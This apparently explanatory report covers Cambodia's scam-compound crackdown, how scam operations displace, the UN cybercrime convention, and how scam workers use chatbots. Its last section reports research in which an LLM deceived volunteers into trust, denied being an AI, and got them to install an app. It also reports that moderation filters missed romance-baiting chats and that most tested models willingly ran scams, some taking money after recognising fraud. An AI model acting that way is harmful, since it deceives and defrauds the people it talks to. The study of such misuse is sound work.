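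At three of the 24 sites, Amnesty International collected evidence that managers were still holding people after police raids. In at least four cases, managers moved workers before a raid, probably because police had warned them. One woman, whom the report calls Winta, was held in a compound at Chrey Thum, near the Vietnamese border. Managers told her the police were coming and drove her across the country to another site near Poipet, on the Thai border. A second survivor said a car with military plates led the way. Officials had known about the Chrey Thum compound since at least 2022.

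Amnesty also found that in December 2025 and January 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the state gambling commission approved plans for at least 16 casinos directly linked to known compounds.

Some evidence favours the government. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese group that helps trafficking victims, told the Associated Press that calls for help had fallen drastically but hadn't stopped. Mark Taylor, who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, called confidence in the eradication claim "severely misplaced" in August. In September he told reporters that the government had "indeed closed most of the large compounds" but had done little about the organisations running them, according to ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026). But John Wojcik of TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, said that many large compounds were still active while others had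 dispersed into smaller sites, according to AsiaOne's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

The Miami Herald (2026) reported in June that Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst, also saw signs that compounds were splintering into smaller operations, some in residential areas. In The Star's *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown* (2026), Julia Dickson of CSIS described a shift from big border compounds to smaller ones. She called most of the crackdowns "quite performative" because officials may be warning key people before raids. In October, *Cambodia's Scam Center Cleanup*, by her colleague Quitzon (2026), examined whether the new law, the raids and the search for foreign partners were working.

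Splitting up makes sense if protection has stopped working. In the earlier invented example, a haven site with $20 million in annual revenue, $5 million in costs and a 10% chance of closure had an expected profit of $13 million. If a crackdown raises that chance to 60%, the expected profit falls to 20 × 0.4 − 5 = $3 million. If the same crew spreads across ten rented houses, with total costs of $2 million and a 30% chance of losing each house, its expected profit is 20 × 0.7 − 2 = $12 million. This assumes that small crews earn as much per person as large ones, which may be wrong because guarding captives in ten houses takes more people.

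Nobody outside the government has measured whether the total fell. UNODC's loss estimate covers 2025, so it includes only the first six months of the campaign, and it doesn't separate scams run from Cambodia.

### Who has not been arrested

The campaign has reached some rich men, including Chen Zhi, Jinbei Group founder Liu Ren and former Huione Group chairman Li Xiong, all of whom Cambodia sent to China. Chen and Li were Chinese businessmen who had taken Cambodian citizenship. But the campaign has hardly touched the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the scams, according to The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026). The US Treasury sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a senator and casino owner, in September 2024 over the treatment of trafficked workers at his O'Smach Resort. DW still described him as a senator in March 2026.

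Sinarith responds that building a case against a "mastermind, the co-conspirator, owner, enabler or protector" takes time and evidence, and that revealing an investigation too early lets suspects flee. His concern is reasonable, since 29 suspects are already abroad. The commission also says it has taken legal action against officials. But nearly a year after the nine-point order, Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026) found it still unclear who was being held to account under it. Two leading members of the US Congress have called for considering sanctions on senior Cambodian politicians, including a deputy prime minister.

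### Which pressures moved the government

Several governments were pressing Cambodia at once. The order of events rules out some simple explanations.

China has pressed Cambodia to act for the longest. In 2019 Hun Sen banned online gambling, apparently at Beijing's request, and an estimated 450,000 Chinese had left Cambodia by 2020, according to Asia Sentinel. Large compounds run by Chinese gangs soon spread across the country again. In February 2025 the government set up an anti-scam task force after what Sims describes as acute pressure from China. Chinese demands are the most likely direct cause of Chen's removal, since his arrest followed a joint investigation and Cambodia sent him to China. They may also have helped to start the July campaign, though Hun Manet signed his order only eight days after Amnesty published its first large study of the compounds.

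The indictment and the sanctions on Prince Group can't have started that campaign, because they came three months after it began. The sanctions on Ly Yong Phat were already ten months old when it began, but how much they influenced the government is unknown. The October measures may still have set off the events that led to Chen's arrest. In GI-TOC's account, the indictment and the seizures that followed caused enough outrage to make China press Cambodia harder. In October 2025, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also met a Cambodian deputy prime minister to restart suspended defence cooperation. Whether Hegseth asked for action on the compounds is unknown, so any link between the warmer relations and the raids is a guess.

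South Korea's influence is the easiest to trace, and it was narrow. Police had long known about scam operations on Bokor mountain, in Kampot province, but acted only after a South Korean man's death there caused a national scandal in his country, according to Amnesty International. South Korea sent a vice foreign minister, and on 16 October 2025 Hun Manet promised her that Cambodia would catch the suspect and protect Koreans. Even then the authorities didn't fully shut the Bokor sites.

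Thailand's border dispute with Cambodia turned into five days of fighting in late July 2025 and nearly three weeks more in December. In the second round, Thai forces struck at least six casino and hotel complexes associated with scams, according to CSIS. Shelling at the O'Smach Resort killed a security guard and injured at least five people. Witnesses said foreign workers couldn't leave during the bombardment and had to keep working while explosions shook the building. Thailand said Cambodian troops were using the complexes to launch drones and store weapons, while Cambodia said they were ordinary hotels and casinos. No independent source has confirmed either account, though CSIS notes that compounds are often the most substantial buildings along the border, which makes military use plausible.

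Thai leaders had political reasons to call this a war on scams, since an election was due in February 2026 and the phrase made Cambodia look like the criminal side in a territorial dispute. The strikes did empty some buildings, and Reuters' *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reported that Thai troops had occupied a compound at O'Smach. Hundreds of workers reportedly left on foot, and some may have found another employer. We can learn little about Cambodian policy from the strikes, because Cambodia's government didn't choose them.

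The largest exodus from the compounds ran from December 2025 to April 2026. In that period Thailand bombed the border, Cambodia handed over Chen, parliament passed the new law and the government promised to finish the crackdown by the end of April. There is no good way to separate the effects of these events. Hun Manet says the industry "is destroying our honest economy" by driving off tourists and investors, and all of these pressures raised that cost. The 2019 ban is a reason to doubt that it will stay high. Jason Tower of GI-TOC told DW that senior figures in the industry were waiting for Cambodia to declare success so they could establish "a new normal".

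### The people turned out

Amnesty International interviewed 73 people who had been held in 20 compounds. All of them met the international definition of a trafficking victim, but the authorities had recognised none of them as victims. The interviews show how officials treated people with strong claims to protection, but not what share of all workers were captives, because Amnesty often finds survivors through rescue groups.

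Under Cambodian guidelines from 2015, officials should presume that a possible trafficking victim is a victim until they have investigated. Police instead put many people who got out of the compounds into immigration detention, without access to lawyers or embassies. Officials made them pay for overstaying their visas, and some had to borrow the money. In April 2026 only one shelter in the country was accepting people from the compounds, and it had room for 100.

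Winta spent ten days in a dark room near Poipet, where her captors handcuffed and beat her. Then they drove her and others to the edge of town at night and left them there. Police arrived soon afterwards with an electric baton, photographed each of them and threatened to take them back to the compound if they stayed in the area. She had no passport, and nobody answered when she called several countries' consular services.

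Under the April law, people forced to work in scam centres are victims whom the state must protect. Amnesty's interviews ended the same month, too early to show whether the state does so. For people who leave a compound with no money or papers, another scam job may be the quickest offer available. Baroud warned in June that crackdowns like Cambodia's put survivors at risk of being trafficked again.

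## Where scam operations have spread, and what treaties reach them

Some of the crews that left Myanmar's compounds in late 2025 went to Cambodia and places farther away, and Cambodia has since closed many of its own large sites. Crews can relocate to many places because a scam centre needs little beyond staff, computers and an internet connection. But local criminals built many of the world's scam centres without help from groups in the Mekong region, so a scam centre in a new country is weak evidence that a crew moved there.

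### Compounds, offices, villas and prisons

In *A World of Deceit*, Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) describe scam centres in 27 countries and the Western Balkans. They commissioned ten case studies, mostly on known hubs, so a country may be missing from their map because nobody examined it.

Walled compounds are the largest and most profitable form of scam operation, and they need protection from powerful people because they are easy to see. Most are in Southeast Asia, though researchers have also reported some near Dubai and Ajman in the United Arab Emirates.

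Scam operations are harder to spot in offices than in compounds. In the Dominican Republic, one tower can hold a lawful call centre on one floor and a scam on another. A Belgrade operation that police uncovered in 2023 had registered all its workers and paid their taxes.

Apartments and villas are even easier to abandon. Some Brazilian networks rent farmhouses through sites such as Airbnb, bring their own routers and leave within five days so that police can't trace their internet address. In South Africa, cells of up to six people work for Nigerian confraternities, secretive networks that grew out of university fraternities. The cells share scripts and technical staff, sometimes across continents, so a house with six scammers may be part of a very large organisation.

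Prisons are also havens for scams. In Colombia, guards direct prisoners who call victims on smuggled phones. By one account, the guard in charge takes about half the profit and the caller keeps about 10%. Some of these prisoners are serving more than 40 years, so another conviction would do little to deter them. Amerhauser and Goodwin found no sign that the prisoners use AI.

Scam centres can buy police protection cheaply. In Ukraine, they reportedly pay $10,000 to $15,000 a month. The Ukrainian industry earns an estimated $1 billion a month and had 1,000 to 2,000 centres at its peak in 2023, according to GI-TOC's *Scammers' Paradise?* (2026). That works out at $500,000 to $1 million a month per centre, of which protection would take 1% to 3%. The estimates may come from different dates, but even a share several times higher would hardly deter anyone.

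### Who moved and who was already there

Scam operations can spread without being displaced, as when a syndicate expands by opening a second office while the first keeps running, or when a local gang copies the syndicate's methods without moving.

The move of scam operations from Israel to Georgia is one of the better documented. Israeli firms sold "binary options", fraudulent investments that were essentially bets on the price of an asset, and the authorities ignored companies that sold only to foreigners. Israel banned the overseas sales in 2017. GI-TOC says the law apparently drove some firms to Georgia and Ukraine, but one company, Envirotech, seems to have expanded before the ban, perhaps because it expected it. Envirotech opened its first call centre in the Georgian capital in 2016 and closed its Israeli side the following year.

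Scam operations found strong protection in Georgia. Interviewees told GI-TOC that corrupt Georgian officials helped set up call centres and shielded them. Some of the interviewees oppose the government, so their claims should be treated with caution, but prosecutors have also accused a former head of the State Security Service of taking bribes from scam centres. East Asian crime groups have recently arrived in Georgia too.

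Nigeria's scam industry is largely home-grown. Since 2020, houses known as "Hustle Kingdoms" have multiplied in its cities. A "chairman" usually pays the rent and keeps 60% or 70% of the takings. The scammers rely mainly on staying hidden. If that fails, they bribe police, as one group told researchers: "When we get into trouble we pay them and they let us go."

Foreign syndicates have joined them. In December 2024 Nigerian authorities arrested 792 people in one Lagos building, of whom 148 were Chinese and 40 Filipino. One expert thinks some of the foreigners may have left the Philippines after its government announced a ban that July on offshore gaming operators, licensed online casinos that scam centres had used as fronts. If so, the ban displaced at most a quarter of the people arrested. Fortune reported that UN researchers had also found Asian-led centres in Zambia and Angola, and described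 the spread as hedging, so the syndicates may be keeping their old sites.

Nigerian confraternities have in turn moved into South Africa by choice. Amerhauser and Goodwin's sources cite its good internet and banks, and say victims are less suspicious of a payment to Cape Town than to Lagos. The site-choice inequality assumes that a site earns the same wherever it is, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a better-run country can be more profitable.

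New scam operations in Sri Lanka most likely come from Southeast Asia. Amerhauser and Goodwin show that the Philippine business model spread to Sri Lanka, but local people could have copied it. People in Sri Lanka have registered gambling or technology companies as fronts for scams, much as operators did in the Philippines. The registration seems to be most of their protection, and it doesn't protect them very well. *Singapore agencies join INTERPOL anti-fraud operation* (Yusof, 2026) reports that police arrested hundreds of suspects in Sri Lankan scam centres during a three-month international operation in 2026.

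### What criminologists have found about displacement

Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a journal of the UN's crime research institute, calls the dominant pattern in the scam industry "displacement rather than disruption". This claim is worth checking because studies of ordinary crime rarely find that crime simply moves. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, with 574 observations in total. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places the project hadn't covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know where the extra policing stops. When crime did move to nearby areas, less tended to move than was prevented.

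David Weisburd and colleagues (2006) studied whether crime moved to nearby streets after police cracked down on a drug market and a prostitution area in Jersey City. They found no such movement, and the nearby streets improved too. Moving would have meant working in unfamiliar places, entering other people's territory and losing customers.

Bowers and Shane Johnson had proposed a way to measure such effects in 2003. In simplified form it is

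quotient = change in the surrounding area ÷ change in the target area

with both changes measured against a control area that the police left alone. Suppose raids remove 10,000 scam workers from one town while neighbouring towns gain 4,000, and nothing changes in the control area. The quotient is 4,000 ÷ −10,000 = −0.4, and the total has fallen by 6,000. A quotient below −1 would mean that the raids had made things worse overall, and a positive one that the neighbouring towns had improved too.

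Nobody can calculate this for KK Park. Its former workers scattered too widely to define an obvious "surrounding area", and there is no clean control area because a crew can set up almost anywhere.

Online scammers also have less reason than drug dealers to stay in one place. Their victims are on the internet and don't notice when an operation moves, and Amerhauser and Goodwin point out that scammers don't need to establish turf. They do need local protection, which takes time and contacts to arrange. That may be why so many crews in Myanmar moved to sites guarded by the same militia.

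Some good evidence on online crime comes from a different business, "booters", which are websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. Ben Collier and colleagues (2019) found that closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but an FBI operation against many of them in December 2018 cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. They could measure this because they had five years of data on attacks around the world. Scams leave no comparable record. Victims report late or never, and their reports seldom reveal where the scammer was, so a similar temporary fall in scams would be hard to notice.

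### What the UN cybercrime convention requires, and of whom

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It requires parties to criminalize acts including hacking, money laundering and fraud committed through computer systems. The text published by the Council of the EU covers deceiving people online so that they lose property, which describes romance baiting well.

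Parties must also empower their police to preserve and seize electronic data, and must help one another obtain electronic evidence of any serious crime. A crime is serious if its maximum sentence is at least four years, so this would cover most kidnapping and trafficking in compounds. A state that refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors, which may not achieve much if the suspect has friends in government.

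The UN Convention against Cybercrime isn't in force. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported that 96 countries had signed and three had ratified by 4 December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States has not signed, and has set up its own strike force against scam centres.

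Most of the host countries have signed the treaty. Cambodia, Laos, Nigeria, South Africa and Sri Lanka did so on the first day, in October 2025. Of the 27 countries on Amerhauser and Goodwin's list, 19 had signed by 29 September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Armenia, El Salvador, Georgia, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates had not. Propp counts one more signatory than the database, so one of these eight may have signed since. None of the 27 has ratified it.

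The three states that ratified the convention all rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

### The rights objections

Each country sets its own prison sentences, so each decides what counts as a serious crime. A government that jails its critics for five years could use the convention to request a critic's messages, and a government with similar laws would have little reason to refuse. The convention allows but does not require a state to refuse a request if it has good reason to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. Cambodia, which jailed one of Sims's researchers, has signed the convention.

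Some governments already want to add to the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and a broader Russian one that covers "extremism" and the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have first asked for evidence of a gap in existing law. There doesn't appear to be much of a gap for AI scams, since the convention applies whatever technology the fraudster uses.

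Another part of China's proposal matters more for compounds because it could make companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using them. Such a rule could reach the compounds' suppliers, but it could also push these companies to monitor all their customers, and police in some countries would probably want access to the results. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. Propp fears that it will give Russia another opportunity to promote state control of information.

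### Interpol's year

Interpol passes information between national police forces, which make the arrests. Its largest fraud operation of 2026 involved 97 countries and led to over 5,800 arrests, according to Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). Officers also intercepted $293 million and blocked more than 31,000 bank accounts.

Two police operations in Africa recovered very different shares of the linked losses. Interpol's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) reported that police in 16 countries recovered $4.3 million from scams linked to losses of $45 million, or about 10%. Operation Serengeti III covered 21 countries and led to 1,462 arrests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million*, put the linked losses at more than $385 million, so police recovered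 roughly 27%.

The three operations together recovered or intercepted about $402 million. Interpol's own threat assessment, which Lucente cites, estimates global fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion, over a thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because no police operation could reach most of that fraud. Still, arrests depend on national police who are willing to make them, and arrest totals don't distinguish a boss from a worker who couldn't leave. Blocking accounts works better across borders, because a bank in Singapore can stop money on its way to a compound in Myanmar.

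### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, can put pressure on countries that have signed no treaty. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. Banks elsewhere then check payments to and from those countries more carefully, or stop handling them. In an IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

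Cambodia's compounds spread while the country was on the FATF's grey list, from February 2019 to February 2023, even though the economic loss from listing ought to give a government good reason to act. A loss of 7.6% on Sims's GDP figure of $32 billion would be about $2.4 billion. The whole economy would bear that loss, while scam money goes largely to the operators and the people who protect them. Cambodia got off the list by fixing the weaknesses the FATF had identified in its laws and supervision, which it could do without closing the compounds.

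Myanmar has been on the Financial Action Task Force's black list since October 2022, but the scam compounds around Myawaddy kept growing. The junta was already under Western sanctions, so it had little more to lose from the listing. Laos was added to the grey list in February 2025.

The FATF's methods may be catching up. Its ministers made fraud an explicit priority in April 2026, according to Lucente. Its regional partner, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), whose members include Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, has published a report on scam hubs and human trafficking, led by Indonesia and UNODC. According to APG (2026), the report contains practical warning signs for banks and police, and case studies of criminals who exploited special economic zones and hid who owned their companies. A bank in Thailand can use the warning signs even if the Cambodian authorities do not.

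### What ratification would add

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and a government that profits from compounds can sign, delay ratification for years and then do little. Willing governments can often cooperate without a treaty. Cambodia handed Chen Zhi over to China before the UN convention was in force. The Karen National Union, a rebel army that can't join the convention, gave Thailand its evidence from Shunda Park.

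Extradition can make a big difference once a suspect leaves a haven. The Milton Group, which had Israeli origins, ran scam call centres in Ukraine and Georgia. Armenia extradited its head in May 2024, and the case ended in February 2026 with a sentence of seven and a half years, GI-TOC reports. In Georgia, defendants from the linked Morgan Group paid a collective fine of €5 million under a plea deal and went free. The UN convention would provide a legal route for extradition between countries that have no extradition agreement. That could help Nigeria and Sri Lanka, whose police arrest suspects from many countries and need evidence from many more.

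The convention could also put some pressure on the countries that join, because the parties will meet regularly to review how it is working. Talks in January 2026 ended without agreement on the participation of outside groups, and one idea under discussion would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, according to Anjum and Abdalla. If the parties adopt it, Amnesty International could be barred from discussing Cambodia's scam compounds at the meetings it attends.

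## How scam workers use chatbots, and whether chatbots could replace them

Scam crews move easily between countries, but a large operation still has to bring in, house and guard hundreds of people. Chatbots already do part of their work. If chatbots could do most of it, an operator would have much less need for a walled compound or for the officials and militias who protect it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines interviews with five scam victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, a week-long experiment comparing a chatbot with human partners, and a test of the filters AI companies offer for catching harmful chats.

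### Who does what in a scam company

The interviews ran from 2022 to 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and for safety took notes instead of recording. Recruiting this way favours people who got out and asked for help, so willing workers are probably underrepresented. That matters more for questions about coercion than about daily tasks.

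A compound can house several scam companies, each with its own divisions. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, using floor plans drawn by trafficking survivors and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel. About 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The rest managed the business, laundered the money, ran the computer systems and got victims to pay.

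Low-level workers spend most of their day typing. They open social media accounts under identities their bosses have bought, message strangers, and collect basic facts about anyone who replies, such as their job, family, daily routine and investment experience. The team drops people who have little money or keep raising doubts. The worker follows a script to court the rest for weeks or months, then hands them over to senior staff. One insider said of the moment a victim agreed to invest, "My manager took over the account." Of the 145 insiders, 127 described such hand-offs. Senior staff handle the last stage because it is short and a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

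The 87% figure is based on a single division, although Gressel and colleagues sometimes apply it to scam labour in general. The evidence for the broad pattern is stronger because many insiders described the hand-off.

### What chatbots do now

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of daily operations, and 30 said workers reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Managers gave strict orders to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. China has executed compound bosses, while the United States has mostly sanctioned them, so an operator who worries about arrest has good reason to prefer an American supplier.

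Gressel and colleagues call a chatbot use "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 insiders described it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did. Workers mostly copy text into the chatbot and paste the result back into the conversation.

| Task | How common | What the worker still does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting messages in a chosen tone, such as "upper-class professional" | Routine | Writes a rough draft and sends the result |
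| Translating into languages the worker can't speak | Routine | Pastes messages in both directions |
| Drafting replies from the chat history | Routine | Supplies the history and sends the reply |
| Swapping faces on short video calls | Routine | Sits in front of the camera |
| Writing varied opening messages | Pilot | Takes over when somebody answers |
| Sharing instructions that have worked well with the chatbot | Pilot | Picks one and uses it |
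| Generating replies to several victims at once | Pilot | Oversees the conversations |

Because chatbots can translate, a syndicate that wants to target a new country no longer has to recruit people who speak its language. "It is all ChatGPT now," said one worker, who spoke no English. The insiders listed Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian among the languages they now used on victims.

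Scam workers also use face-swapping software to change their appearance on video calls. Romance-baiting scammers used to need a stand-in who resembled the photographs whenever a victim insisted on a video call. One insider's all-male team shared a laptop with software that replaced the caller's face, so they could all use one persona on several victims. A Vietnamese worker described using a similar laptop to pass as Chinese or Japanese.

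Some deepfake calls now do far more than briefly reassure a victim that a lover is real. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom meeting in which a victim saw convincing deepfakes of Singapore's prime minister, president and other officials discussing funding connected to the Strait of Hormuz. A fake lawyer then took over the call, and the victim lost $3.8 million. The scammers may have had no connection to a compound, but here too they switched to a different character to collect the money.

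Workers also use chatbots to answer questions about subjects they don't know. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in KK Park until April 2025, posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer to win over American estate agents. When they asked about cryptocurrency or local housing markets, he pasted their questions into the free version of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025). Reuters couldn't verify every detail, but an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was one of several Kenyans freed from compounds that year.

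Okindo's bosses required him to keep at least ten targets in conversation. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took from India to Myanmar, handled more than 100 people on a typical shift, according to Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella across dozens of profiles, with orders to make each victim fall in love within four days. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month from at least 17 countries. The targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. "Everyone is a robot there," he said. Associated Press' *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) identifies the compound as Tai Chang. He said his employers there beat him for underperforming.

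Koorimannil can't have courted all 50,000 people as Ella. If he kept 100 conversations going and each lasted four days, he would have courted about 750 people in a month, or 1.5% of the total. Most of the others presumably ignored the first message or soon stopped replying. Even a 16-hour shift leaves less than ten minutes a day for each of 100 people. He could work at that pace because he used software with American AI models built in, which can generate automatic replies and track staff performance, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

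Managers use chatbots too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages and forge passports and legal notices. Some of its users also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and translated discussions about visa overstays. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

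### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could build trust without a worker. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was an LLM agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a machine.

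Both partners followed a week-long agenda adapted from scammers' playbooks, starting with small talk and moving on to more personal subjects. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a phone app. The app was harmless, but the request simulated a scammer asking a victim to install a fake investment platform.

Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. In final questionnaires, they reported trusting the LLM partner more than the human one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection. The LLM's lead in perceived reliability was small enough to be due to chance. Volunteers sent the LLM 70% to 80% of their messages, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% for the human partner's.

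The installation result is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to ten people who installed the LLM's app and four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues published no significance test for this difference, and its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, the usual exact test for paired answers gives p of about 0.03. If nobody installed both, it gives about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the LLM recommended a productivity tool, each with its own cover story, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

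The volunteers also had little reason to be suspicious, because they had agreed to chat and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. The trial therefore can't show whether an LLM could hold the attention of a stranger who is free to block the number. Installing a free app recommended by someone in a university study is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings.

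The trial's human partners were people from the university with six hours of training. They lacked a compound worker's months of practice and fear of punishment, so real scammers might have done better. But Koorimannil had less than ten minutes a day for each person, and the trial's partners probably had more. A chatbot can give every victim as much time as the victim wants, which may explain part of its lead.

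After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers had doubts during the week, and one asked the partner about AI and believed the denial. Others may have half noticed and kept replying because the study required it, whereas a real target could have stopped.

An early-2025 model kept up a friendship for a week at least as well as lightly trained people did. Running a scam takes much more than that, but keeping up a friendship is close to what 87% of the staff in the Myanmar division do, and the leading models have become much more capable since then.

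### Why the filters missed it

Gressel and colleagues also tested three tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google that developers use to catch harmful messages. They used an LLM to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, all from the stages before the scammer asks for money, and specialists in these scams checked 40% of them.

None of the tools correctly identified any of the conversations as scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as treating a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's tool caught 97.6% of a separate set of invented tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, so it can recognise some kinds of fraud. The other two tools look mainly for abusive language and caught no scams of any kind.

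Tax scams contain threats and demands for payment, but a romance-baiting scam consists mostly of affectionate messages, many of which an honest person could have written. The demand for money comes after a human has taken over from the chatbot, so the company that hosts the chatbot may never see it. The test covered only the text of individual messages, but providers can also look at how an account behaves over time.

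### Would an operator replace captive workers?

Gressel and colleagues think automation of every stage except the last is probably inevitable. They expect syndicates to copy any rival that raises its profits by automating, and they expect raids on compounds to make coerced labour less practical. They also note that workers already use AI for first contact and, increasingly, for early trust-building.

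But Gressel and colleagues' own interviews give reasons to doubt that chatbots could replace scam workers. No insider described a fully automated trust-building stage, let alone a fully automated scam. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its API. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists extracted the money from victims, and Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue because the job involves improvising, reading emotions and managing the fake platform.

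Chatbots that help workers may also delay the point at which replacing them saves money. Suppose a captive costs an operator $40 a day in food, guards and bribes. This figure is invented, but the same reasoning applies to others. A worker with ten conversations costs $4 per conversation per day. If software lets the same worker manage 100, the cost drops to 40 cents, so a fully automated system would have to cost less than 40 cents per conversation per day, instead of less than $4, to be cheaper.

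Cost is probably less of a barrier now than it was at the time of those interviews. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten current models to run a common marketplace scam where a seller offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations. The simulations cost about 2.5 cents per payment, including the buyer's side.

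The buyers were also models, instructed to play characters who wanted the furniture and told that they were in a simulation. The 61% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often people would pay. The cost and the models' willingness to play the seller are more informative. Eight of the ten models did so in almost every conversation, while xAI's Grok refused every time. In 133 conversations, a seller model recognised that the exchange looked like a scam but still took the money.

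A romance scam takes far more messages than a furniture sale. The typical successful sale in Squire's tests took three turns. A romance with 40 turns a day for 60 days would be 800 times as long and cost about $20 at the same rate, or more if the model has to reread the history each time. In the invented example above, a worker with 100 conversations costs $24 per victim over the same period. Neither the model nor the worker is clearly cheaper at these rough prices, though the price of running models keeps falling. Both cost far less than the tens of thousands of dollars that victims often lose.

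The marketplace scam also differs from romance baiting in that the model collects the money itself. A $70 scam doesn't need a senior specialist to close the deal. Automation may therefore spread first in quick, low-value scams that were never worth a worker's time, perhaps run by people who have never owned a compound. However, Squire tested only the conversation. A real scammer also needs marketplace accounts that survive moderation and a way to move the money.

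Compounds collect fees and ransoms from captives, which they can't do with chatbots. Gressel and colleagues heard of workers being overcharged for basic amenities, including one billed for "breathing seaside air", and of a family that paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. USIP assumed that a scammer takes in $350 a day. At that rate, the ransom equals about 114 days of work.

### What 2026 shows so far

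The UN's migration agency reported in July 2026 that trafficking into Asian scam centres was rising, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Trafficking should be falling if syndicates had started replacing workers with chatbots on a large scale. Some of the rise may come from better detection, because raids in Myanmar and Cambodia released thousands of people who could then ask for help. But the recruiters' fake job advertisements still offered well-paid roles to educated English speakers, which would be odd if chatbots had made language skills unnecessary.

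A global UNODC report released in November 2026 found that trafficking for criminal activities, which includes forced scamming, had become the third most commonly detected form of trafficking. According to Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026), authorities and researchers now also report such scam operations in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. The victim numbers are from 2024, when the use of ChatGPT in compounds was still fairly new, so they don't cover what has happened since.

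More recently, the Poipet network used ChatGPT to write to victims while also using it to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs, with flights, meals and visas included. The network would have had no reason to fly people in to hold these conversations if it had automated them.

The raids at KK Park in October 2025 tested the idea that police pressure would push syndicates towards automation. At least some operators kept their workers and moved them to other compounds. That doesn't rule out a slower shift to automation, since operators fleeing a raid don't have time to build an automated system.

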